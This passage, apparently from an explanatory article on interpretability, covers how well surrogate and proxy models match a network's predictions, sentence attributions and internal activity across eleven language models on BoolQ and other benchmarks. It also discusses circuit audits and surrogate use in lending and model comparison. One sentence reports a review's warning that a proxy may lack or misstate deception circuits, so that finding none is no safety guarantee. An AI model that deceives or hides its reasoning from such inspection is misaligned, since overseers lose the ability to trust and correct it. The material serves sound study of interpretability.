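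The comparison covered eleven models: four Llama models, four Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. It excluded the GPT-5 and Claude families because they don't provide the probabilities the method needs. The main task was the 3,270-question validation set of BoolQ, a benchmark of true-or-false questions about short passages.

For each question, they calculated the log-odds, which is the log probability of "true" minus the log probability of "false". Prediction fidelity is the squared correlation between two models' log-odds. They then deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time and recorded the change in log-odds. Attribution fidelity is the squared correlation between two models' changes, so it measures whether the models rely on the same sentences. They also compared internal activity for the five open models they ran themselves.

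| What the two models are compared on | Median squared correlation |
|---|---|
| Log-odds of the answer | 0.72 |
| Effect of deleting a sentence | 0.45 |
| Attention to each part of the prompt | 0.90 |
| Size of the internal change after a deletion | 0.84 |
| Alignment of that change with the answer | 0.20 |

The last two rows explain how models can look similar inside and still respond differently. Let Δ*z* be the change that a deletion makes to a model's final internal representation, and *v* the direction that separates "true" from "false". The change in log-odds is

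$$\Delta\ell=\lVert\Delta z\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert\cos\theta$$

where θ is the angle between the two. The models largely agreed on how big Δ*z* was but not on its angle, and the angle determines whether a deletion pushes the answer towards "true", towards "false" or nowhere. One model's attention accounted for well under 1% of the variation in another model's deletion effects.

Deleting single words instead of sentences lowered attribution fidelity to 0.17, while prediction fidelity stayed at 0.72. Attribution fidelity was also lower than prediction fidelity on three other benchmarks. The medians were 0.15 against 0.22 on WinoGrande, where models fill in a blank in a sentence, and 0.33 against 0.79 on RACE, a multiple-choice reading test. On ANLI, where models judge whether one statement follows from another, they were about 0.3 against 0.5.

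Part of the gap between prediction and attribution fidelity comes from pooling the questions. Two competent models both give high log-odds when the answer is "true" and low ones when it is "false", which creates a strong correlation even if their finer judgements are unrelated. Among questions whose answer is "true", median prediction fidelity was 0.50 and median attribution fidelity was 0.43. Among those that both models answered correctly, the order reversed, with 0.21 for prediction and 0.56 for attribution. The study therefore shows that a high score for outputs or internal activity does not guarantee a high score for attributions, but it does not show that models generally agree more about answers than about reasons.

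An open model can still be a useful guide on some prompts. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5 14B to predict which sentence of a passage influenced GPT-4o most. On the one-third of prompts where a single sentence most strongly supported Qwen's answer, it picked the right sentence 82% of the time, compared with 63% for a simple word-overlap rule and 29% for chance. On the remaining prompts, it was right 47% of the time. Qwen's confidence in its answer didn't help identify the prompts where it predicted well.

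### The proxy fidelity problem

Researchers with access to a network's internals often replace parts of it with a simpler proxy, such as a transcoder or a sparse autoencoder. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that a proxy may reproduce a network's activity using a different algorithm and may contain features or circuits that the network lacks. It therefore argues that finding no deception circuits in a proxy is far from a useful safety guarantee.

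The review suggests testing proxies with interchange interventions. A researcher copies an internal value from the network's run on one input into its run on another, makes the matching swap in the proxy, and checks whether both outputs change in the same way. This would distinguish the two |*x*| networks because it tests their parts as well as their outputs. The review also expresses hope for a theorem that limits how far a proxy's computation can differ from the network's when its reconstruction is accurate. The |*x*| networks show that no such limit can be based on outputs alone.

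Access to a network's internals makes some questions answerable. An audit by He and colleagues covered 223 claims about circuits in seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, and interventions confirmed 220 of them at a chosen error rate. The claims were narrow, for example that two attention heads are enough to carry an answer. Complete explanations are harder to determine. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) enumerated the candidate explanations of networks small enough to search fully, and found that several circuits and several algorithms could fit the same network.

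### Uses that need only fidelity

Many practical questions are about outputs, and a surrogate doesn't have to work like the network to answer them. For example, a lender might want to forecast how a network's risk scores will change if applicants' incomes fall by 5%. Any of the surrogates for the two income records would give nearly the same forecast, despite their very different weights, as long as the two records keep moving together.

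Rudin objects that if a surrogate agrees with the black box 90% of the time, it is wrong the other 10%, so nobody can trust a given explanation. This is a strong objection to using a surrogate to justify one person's parole decision, but it is weaker for totals and averages. The errors of a least-squares surrogate with an intercept average zero over the measured points, which means many individual errors cancel when the new cases resemble the measured ones.

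Output-level evidence can also reveal that a network depends on something it should ignore. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), although critical of explaining black boxes, grants that an explanation sometimes shows that a network misclassified an image because it relied on the wrong part. The surrogate must be fitted to points where the suspect input varies separately from the others. LIME's random masks vary words separately, so the large weight on "Posting" in the classifier of religious posts was good evidence that the classifier depended on that word. In a table with correlated columns, the tester should change the suspect column alone and query the network again. A change in the output proves, without any knowledge of the internals, that the network depends on that column, at least for that input.

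Surrogates can also help compare two networks, such as a network before and after an update. According to lecture slides from Politecnico di Torino (2024), comparison is easier when both explanations use the same representation. If both surrogates are fitted by least squares with the same features and measured points, their difference is the least-squares surrogate of the difference between the networks. The held-out residuals also subtract, so the leave-one-out error of the comparison can be computed without further refits.

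Two surrogates can each match their own network well and still give a poor comparison of the networks, so the comparison's error is worth calculating. Suppose each network's outputs have a variance of 1 and each surrogate scores 0.95, so each has an error of 0.05. If the difference between the networks has a variance of 0.12 and the surrogates' errors are unrelated, the comparison has an error of 0.10 and a score of only 0.17. The difference between the surrogates' weights would then miss most of what the update changed.
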